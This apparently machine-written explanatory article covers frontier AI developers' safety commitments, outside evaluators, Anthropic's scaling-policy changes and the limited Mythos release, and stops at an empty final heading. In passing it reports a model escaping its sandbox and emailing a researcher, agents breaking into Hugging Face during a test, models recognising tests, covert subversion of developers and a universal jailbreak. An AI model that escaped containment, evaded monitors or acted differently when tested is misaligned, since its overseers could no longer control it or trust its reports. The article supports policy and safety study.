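# Unilateral safety commitments by frontier AI developers and the outside evaluation of their models

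## What frontier developers promise, and who checks it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The two most relevant here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google, Meta and xAI are also frontier developers. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) criticizes the fact that these companies make the final decision on what to release and when.

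Since 2023, frontier AI developers have tried to earn trust by publishing promises about how they will make decisions. They usually do this in a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to levels of model capability or risk. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023. Outsiders have to work out what each promise requires and how to tell whether the developer has kept it.

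### From training run to release

Developers first pretrain a model, using a cluster of computers to adjust its weights, an enormous set of internal numbers, until it predicts text well. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards the attempts that succeed. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and can test them before training ends.

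OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's development and use into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are sealed environments without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. External deployment makes it available to people and organisations more broadly. Internal deployment is easy to overlook because it often comes before a public release and sometimes happens without one, so employees may already be using a model to write code when nobody outside the company knows it exists.

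OpenAI's Preparedness Framework constrained the company's own staff before any customer had seen GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, with the model still in development, OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the framework's "critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company stopped any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

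On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, which made stronger safeguards a requirement. Two days later it began releasing the model to some cybersecurity customers. Other paying customers were to follow, but users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan did not get access, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. By the end of the month OpenAI had withdrawn the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Hale reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026).

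A promise can also apply before training starts. By late October 2026 Anthropic had decided to delay pretraining its next model, and at the end of November it said the delay was at least six weeks. It wanted the time to better protect its model weights against theft and to improve alignment, the work of making a model pursue what its developers intend.

### Four kinds of promise

Some developers promise to have their models tested. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities. An outsider can check this promise fairly easily, since the testers know whether they had access to the model and for how long.

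Others promise to disclose information, usually in a system card, a technical document that accompanies a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on internal deployment and reports outside alignment tests by a British government institute and by Apollo Research. Anyone can check that a developer has published a card, but it is much harder to tell what the card leaves out.

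Some developers promise to install safeguards, which are protections around a model. OpenAI's framework requires more safeguards as capability rises, and the company now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. To check such a promise, an outsider has to attack or inspect the safeguards, and the attempt can come too late. In April 2026, the British institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a general method of getting round its safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version before release.

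The last kind of commitment is a promise to hold back. Anthropic's clearest example is a waiting period, a fixed time during which a developer may not use a new model to build more capable successors. According to the wording reproduced in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not apply it to research that aims to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, objects that the company itself draws the line between capability research and safety research, and that outsiders cannot observe whether it keeps the promise. The objection has some merit, because outsiders cannot see whether a model is idle inside a company unless the company gives them access, whereas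 customers who expected a product can at least see that its release is delayed.

Some statements about holding back fall short of a promise. At Astra's launch, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company must be willing to slow down when it is not confident enough in safety. He named no threshold or specific action, so it is hard to say what would count as a breach.

### Unilateral, conditional and legally binding promises

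A unilateral commitment is one that a developer makes whether or not its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside checkers who work inside the company for an extended period. This was the first step of a three-step plan, and the only one that Anthropic took on alone. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company's good safety practice pushes rivals to adopt it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon pledged to admit embedded evaluators too.

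A conditional commitment binds a developer only while its rivals accept comparable limits, or while it holds a sufficient lead. Tech Trenches described Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down as conditional on every rival doing the same, and predicted that Anthropic would never have to honour it. Such a condition protects the company from falling behind, but it also means that the promise lapses for everyone if a single rival refuses.

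Neither sort of commitment gives the public much to enforce, but a statute does. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and New York followed with the RAISE Act, which the blogger thezvi described in *AI #148* as the state's version of SB 53. A legal requirement does not settle what a company writes, though. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that developers will write one document to comply with the law and use another in practice. In June 2026 Amodei also asked for federal rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research and development.

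A company can still face legal risk for what it says about a voluntary act. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing that mentioned a delay to pretraining. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. A pause is a halt to a named activity, such as training or release, for a set time or until some condition holds. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for pacing and calls a stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But a developer can pace itself through small pauses. OpenAI counts both its interruptions of internal training and its withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra as pacing. Reports of a "pause" are therefore hard to interpret unless they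 specify which activity stopped. Anthropic, for example, kept selling new models, including two it had released in November, while its next pretraining run was on hold.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems build more capable successors; it is "full" when no human takes part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, traces the company's progress towards it. Until 2023 its staff wrote their own code. They then began to copy short snippets from chatbots, and later had coding agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) edit whole files. By mid-2026 the agents could run code and pass hours of work to other agents. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. The company said full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

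In November METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the gain. Sceptics answered that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster.

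Faster progress makes a safety review out of date sooner, even if the review is as good as before. Suppose that a proper review of a new model takes six weeks. If capabilities grow twice as fast as before, then by the end of the review the developer's newest system is as far ahead of the reviewed one as twelve weeks of progress would once have put it. If the model under review is meanwhile helping to build the next one, an undetected fault could also affect its successor. Amodei fears that the process, left unchecked, will outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

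Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, separates "weak" recursion, in which a technology is a key input to its own production, from "strong" recursion. The author thinks handing control of AI development to AI would be a bad idea and supports laws against it, but he objects that the public argument treats any use of AI to improve AI as if it meant handing over control. A rule against using AI to speed up AI development would affect much of the present work that a rule against full self-improvement would leave alone.

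### The outside checkers

A third-party evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Some are government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested GPT-5.5 and Astra, examines models for dangerous capabilities and tests their safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (originally the US AI Safety Institute), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

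In August 2024 the American institute signed memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it called the first of their kind. It was to receive major new models from each company before and after public release, and to work with the companies on evaluating them and reducing risk. It also planned to give the companies safety feedback jointly with the British institute. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* observed that the agreements went further than the voluntary commitments that 16 companies had by then made to the White House, because they let government staff review the models. The agreements did not give the staff a veto, and, as Transformer pointed out in 2026, developers have no obligation to act on either institute's findings.

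Small research groups, most of them nonprofits, do much of the remaining work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what AI systems can do on their own and has investigated incidents at the companies. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. SecureBio focuses on biological risks, such as the help a model might give someone making a pathogen. Transluce has taken on a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests to find what they miss.

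Commercial firms also take part in outside evaluation. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, leads the work of Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, and Anthropic pays for that work. Goodfire will use its tools for interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, to analyse OpenAI's models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire is partly a supplier.

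### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluator tests a model by giving it tasks and scoring the results. The hard part is elicitation, which means getting the model to do the most it can so that the test does not understate its abilities. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Even a good test covers only what the evaluator set out to measure. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 dealt with the model's ability to speed up AI research and expressly left out its alignment. Someone who reads that METR "evaluated" the model could easily assume that the assessment was broader.

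An audit examines the company, including whether staff followed the safety policy, what happened in an incident, and who approved the next step. The model itself is of limited use for this, and training records, internal logs and conversations with employees matter more. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI includes both auditing and model testing. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists the claims that Apollo will examine. One is that strong tests do not elicit attempts by the models to subvert their developers, and another is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo can study both by experiment. It will also examine whether training rewarded subversion and whether models have attempted it during internal use, but for that it depends on records that OpenAI holds.

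Amodei promised embedded evaluators employee-like access, meaning access to systems, documents and staff close to what the developer's own risk assessors have. He compares the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and METR had sent six people. Developers also tend to keep the right to redact information from an evaluator's report before publication. Anthropic used this right to remove the analysis of possible bottlenecks from METR's study of acceleration.

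### Chronology

- July 2023: leading developers make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act.
- June 2026: Amodei calls for mandatory testing of advanced models.
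- July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.
- August 2026: OpenAI slows its frontier training, as Gonzales reported in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra.
- 12 September 2026: Altman matches Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators.
- 29 September 2026: large developers sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
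- October 2026: Anthropic agrees to give METR staff employee-level access.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei announces the 14-day waiting period and the delay to pretraining, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).
- 1 December 2026: Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that developers should pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

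## The case for committing before rivals do

A company that adopts a safety measure alone takes on a burden its rivals don't, at least at first. The main argument for doing it anyway is that others will follow. This idea is called the race to the top, and Amodei says he and his colleagues founded Anthropic on it. One developer shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good press then pushes others to adopt it.

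He insists that this does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI, but even a sympathetic writer can describe it that way. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, the computer scientist David Bau (2026) summarised the plan as building the most powerful AI first, so that a safety-conscious company sets the norms. Bau admitted that this reasoning had always sounded a little odd to him, and even convenient.

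### How much depends on the builder

The argument begins with Amodei's view that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do. He recalls people talking as if that chance were fixed, like a roll of the dice. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards around it and on how the developer tested them. Whether people keep control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well researchers can see what happens inside it, and whether anyone will hold it back when something looks wrong. He says the right choices can make the risks very small.

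Amodei also assumes that many organisations could build powerful AI, so one careful company cannot stop the technology from being built by staying out. In September he wrote that abstaining would either deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian states.

Thezvi says Amodei asserts the first claim without arguing for it. Thezvi grants that safeguards handle most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that competent operation and moderate caution will be enough for later ones. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but Thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this.

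Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how long alignment will take. In September Amodei thought that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China. If he is right, even a practice that every American company copied would probably fall short without an international agreement.

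### A working example

According to this argument, one company has to go first because rivals can dismiss an untried measure as impractical. Amodei expects other companies to adopt technical safety methods once Anthropic has published them. The company that goes first also has to succeed commercially, because its bankruptcy would suggest to rivals that careful development and success are incompatible. In September Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed.

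Anthropic applied this reasoning when it offered to admit embedded evaluators, a step it could take on its own. The other two steps of Amodei's plan, agreement among developers in democratic countries and agreement with authoritarian governments, both need someone else's consent. He also warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

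Amodei also sees evaluators as the means of verifying any later agreement on pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. Competitors who agree to slow down will each suspect the others of cheating, so an agreement is worth little until someone can check compliance this way. Amodei thinks laws will take time to pass while AI advances quickly. Companies could set voluntary standards in the meantime, and he expects that to go better if evaluators work permanently inside the companies.

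Amodei saw the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason to move at once. He thought it was a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, because similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

Altman called the pledge "a great idea" when he matched it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, though Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions a matching commitment only from Altman. The pledge then proved harder to carry out than to make. Thezvi calls the commitment excellent but says that neither company has given evaluators full employee-like access, because both have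 intellectual property to protect. Rivals can therefore also learn from a working example how difficult a practice is and which parts of it the first company left out.

### Who rewards the first company

Amodei gives most weight to recruitment. He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice it was known for, which he calls X. When such candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the deciding factor. He reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies nearly always take much more interest in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised and mostly implicit.

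The story is plausible because developers compete hard for researchers, but the evidence for it is Amodei's own recollection, and he names no practice, company or date. Thezvi likes the mechanism and thinks its effects are usually good, but he notes that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture. They may therefore cite a practice whether or not it influenced them, giving the companies they turn down a false impression of how much it matters. A process like this would still favour practices that candidates can easily name over those that do the most to reduce risk.

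Customers have sometimes rewarded Anthropic for taking a stand. Early in 2026, the company had a dispute with the Pentagon over a contract. DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal* reports that Anthropic's app rose to first place in Apple's App Store after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. The public seems to have approved of Anthropic's position, though its main rival had just taken the opposite one.

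Amodei has supplied some of the best evidence against this premise. In October Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought conflicted with its reputation. Amodei answered with a list of choices that had helped safety but hurt the company's business, which thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints. One was a filter against biological misuse, set to let almost nothing dangerous through. It also blocks a good deal of legitimate biology, and competitors advertise their more permissive models to the customers it annoys. Another was Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through third countries. As far as Amodei knew, no other frontier developer had copied this refusal, although rivals could see that both practices worked.

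The reward therefore depends on the practice. A practice that attracts researchers without losing many sales should spread easily, but one that drives customers away may not spread at all. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach adds that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. He also notes that the claim that rivals follow Anthropic's lead is hard to falsify. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but large companies under similar regulatory pressure might have written similar documents anyway.

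### From example to law

Lawmakers can bind companies that care little about their reputation. Amodei hopes that detailed public analyses of risk will improve society's oversight of AI, and when he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, he called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. In November he proposed principles for a federal law and presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as showing that it believes in them. A legislator who wants to require evaluators can look at a company that already has them. Amodei does not claim that examples are enough, and the November essay warns against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution".

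Some critics think these commitments are meant to burden competitors. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just had an $81 billion stock market offering can afford government testing, an embedded evaluator and a long wait before using each new model in research, while a newcomer would have to cover the same costs with far less money. This suspicion predates the pacing essays. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that some in Silicon Valley saw Amodei as a "doomer" who wanted to slow AI down and shut out the competition. In August 2026 the investor David Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

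The law Amodei describes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare small firms but still cover a newcomer just as it became a serious rival. Anthropic therefore has something to gain from the law, though a rule can be worth having even if it benefits the company that proposes it.

Anthropic's lobbying is harder to explain away, because the company that set the public example privately offered lawmakers a weaker version of what it was asking for in public. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been pitching a draft bill in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Thezvi judged it not clearly better than passing nothing. An Anthropic policy lead soon said that the company would revise the part overriding state rules, and the November essay says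 that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

### Leading the field and speeding it up

Amodei concedes that the race to the top involves a real tension. The strategy works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise the others' standards, but that company also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has made many mistakes. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

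Calvin's list of what staying in front involves includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip team and heavy spending on computation to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. That addresses the charge that he said one thing and then did another, but staying in front is still in tension with calling for pacing, because a frontier developer's ordinary business speeds the field up.

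Thezvi thinks the trade-off is a bad one. By racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, Anthropic induces others to race too, and in return it gets them to raise their safety standards. If the best standard on offer is still "woefully inadequate", as he believes, then everyone reaches the danger sooner and without enough protection. He also takes up the concession in Amodei's footnote. If a company can raise others' standards from second place, or from joint first, then being ahead adds only some influence. Amodei thinks it adds a great deal. In his reply to Calvin he wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly. Neither man measures the difference, though Amodei's case for leading depends on its size.

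*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes Anthropic's argument in June that it could not pause alone because less cautious developers would overtake it. The post objects that this ignores many of the effects a lone pause might have. Amodei's reasoning lends the objection some support, since he thinks that a leader's example carries special force, and a pause by the leader would be a conspicuous example. But a long pause would also use up the lead that gives the example its force. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who signed a July letter in favour of slowing down said that no company could risk doing so alone.

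### The limited release of Mythos

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave up part of its lead, by its own account, when it held back its Mythos models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that there were signs during training that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before employees could use a model widely. Internal use began on 24 February. The model then proved able to find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Bau recounts that it also broke out of its sandbox, reached the open internet and emailed a researcher who was in a park.

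On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access, for cybersecurity work only, to the launch partners of its Project Glasswing and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations and said that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

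A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that certain questions about cybersecurity and biology go to a different model, Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5. Users who already had access to the preview got Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some of those safeguards removed. The public therefore waited until June for the general abilities and still did not get the hacking abilities.

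The public release came fifteen weeks after internal use began in February and nine weeks after the April announcement. Amodei counts the delay from February, but developers commonly use a model internally before they sell it, so some of those fifteen weeks would have passed anyway. He has not said when Anthropic would otherwise have released the model.

Anthropic had made no promise that required it to wait. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic deserves credit for going further than its own rules required, but an outsider who had read those rules could not have predicted the decision and cannot count on another like it.

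The claim about cost comes from Amodei's October reply to Calvin. He wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" and that releasing the model to everyone would have made much more economic sense. He gave no figure for the lost revenue. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project, but it did not forgo all revenue, since it set a price for participants of $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote.

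Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed the cost. Thezvi accepts that the choices on Amodei's list were expensive but doesn't estimate the cost of any of them, and he suspects that in several cases Anthropic was forced into the choice by other considerations the public cannot see. DT Next reported early in the year that Anthropic expected $19 billion in revenue for 2026, and by August Kahn had it on course for $65 billion a year. This growth does not settle the matter, because the company might have grown faster still with Mythos on sale. Calculating the loss would require Anthropic's abandoned release plan and its sales forecasts.

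The benefit is also uncertain. Amodei says many companies secured their systems before models with such abilities became widely available, but Anthropic itself counted the flaws, and flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. Tech Trenches says an unauthorised group got hold of Mythos on the day of the announcement. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases can concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies and draw money and attention away from repairing weak infrastructure. Glasswing partly addresses this concern because its partners used the model to look for weaknesses, but only organisations Anthropic admitted could do so.

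Some outsiders defended the decision at the time. Bau contrasted it with OpenAI's refusal in 2019 to release its early model GPT-2, which had felt to him like theatre because OpenAI had nothing to lose. Anthropic, he argued, had seen the danger in its own laboratory and held back despite having a fast-growing business and a fierce competitor. He concluded that the race to the top was working, "at least so far", though he wrote this the day after the announcement, before anyone knew how long the decision would last. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, found the security risks credible and called the extra time for defenders a reasonable trade-off.

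Tech Trenches describes the same episode as part of a marketing pattern in which Anthropic's warnings appear close to product launches and fundraising. *When AI builds itself* appeared three days after the company's confidential filing for a stock market listing, and Opus 5.5 followed ten days after the first pacing essay. Tech Trenches admits it cannot prove that anyone planned this. The dates are weak evidence. Anthropic released models on 22 September, 28 September, 7 October and 9 November, so almost any essay that autumn would have appeared close to a launch.

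A commercial motive would not refute Amodei's argument, since the race to the top works only if safety helps a company compete. The difficulty comes when safety no longer helps. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points to a change Anthropic made in February 2026, the month its staff began using Mythos Preview. The company removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the promise to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

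OpenAI faced the same pressure over Astra. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, calls the company's decision to interrupt its biggest training run expensive and admirable. She adds that OpenAI later released the model although its testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe. Each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers, so she thinks no company wants to be the first to slow down. Kaplan's reasoning allows a company to go first with evaluators, filters and a delayed release, which lose it some sales and part of its lead. A company that promises to stop could lose its whole lead, so he thinks that promise has to wait for the competitors.

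## The case for committing only as far as rivals do

If one developer stops alone, a less careful company may take the lead. People who make this argument still want safety measures, but they think a company should commit unilaterally only to what it can sustain under competition, and make its other commitments conditional on rivals accepting similar limits. Anthropic moved to this position in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause.

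Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the danger to the public depends on all developers' models taken together. If one developer stopped to install safeguards while others trained and released models without them, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

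Its rivals have made similar arguments. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. In June OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must settle the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Futurism quotes Kaplan as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models.

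### The old promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, announced in 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each stricter than the one before. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, needed higher-level safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises the old promise as a pause in both development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic hoped the threat of a pause would push its staff to solve safety problems, since solving them would allow training to continue.

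The promise had exceptions. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company use temporary measures if it could not install the required safeguards at once, provided those measures reduced the risk to an acceptable level. From October 2024, a footnote also let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

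The old policy already contained a condition about rivals, but its default was to stop. Anthropic could relax that default only after concluding that another company was behaving dangerously. Version 3.0 reverses the default, so Anthropic may continue unless it finds that it is clearly ahead or that all its serious rivals are safe.

### What Anthropic still promises alone

For each dangerous capability, a table in Version 3.0 lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and those it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk low. Anthropic will not commit on its own to the measures that appear only in the second list.

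For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, the gap is small. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and it expects to meet the industry standard.

The gap between what Anthropic thinks every developer should do and what it promises to do itself is much wider for models that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic thinks every developer of such a model should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state could not steal the weights and cause a catastrophe with them, and that no insider, including its chief executive, could misuse the model. Anthropic itself promises to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development, assess alignment systematically and publish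 findings. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it cannot, on its own, guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

Some of the unilateral promises concern disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals and grades Anthropic's own progress on them. The roadmap replaces part of the pressure the pause promise used to exert, but Anthropic describes the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

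Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk and still go ahead, partly because other companies' models make its own contribution relatively small. If it relies on this "marginal risk" argument, it must publish its comparison with competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Where the argument plays a major role, the report containing it must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect Anthropic's public mission.

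### What depends on competitors

An appendix describes three situations in which competitors' conduct creates an obligation for Anthropic.

If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model, the company must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it can make that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

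If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments of this sort, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall level of protection. It will delay as long as necessary in this case too.

If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

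The appendix requires no delay in a close race in which at least one serious rival is careless, because Anthropic is then not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all safe. A company is also under the most pressure to cut corners in such a race. The policy acknowledges that Anthropic will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its own judgment.

Much also depends on how Anthropic defines "highly capable". In February it defined the term as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the threshold is met if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if overall AI progress has doubled, or is expected to double, and automated research is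 plausibly a major reason. It is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which seems close to the second test. The estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic met that test, because METR looked at well-specified tasks and the policy refers to capabilities overall. Even if Anthropic decided it had crossed the threshold, it would have to delay only if it were clearly ahead or its rivals were all safe.

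### The reasons for the change

Anthropic (2026) published its reasons with the new policy. It said that the need to comply with the old policy had led it to build better safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had implemented the ASL-3 standard unilaterally at a reasonable cost, but that other parts of the plan had failed.

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice, the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

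Another reason was that governments had moved slowly and put competitiveness and growth first. One company might also be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, concluded that security meant to stop the most capable states' top-priority attempts to steal model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

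Unclear thresholds are a reason to write better ones, or to act cautiously when in doubt, as Anthropic says it did. The difficulty of top-level security shows that a company that waited for it might wait a very long time. Neither reason shows that the world is safer if Anthropic continues without adequate safeguards. That conclusion depends on the claim about rivals, which is the least tested of Anthropic's reasons, since Anthropic itself said the situation had not yet arisen.

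Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet. It rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Its choice at least let outsiders see how much the company had given up.

### Broken promises and the freedom to pause

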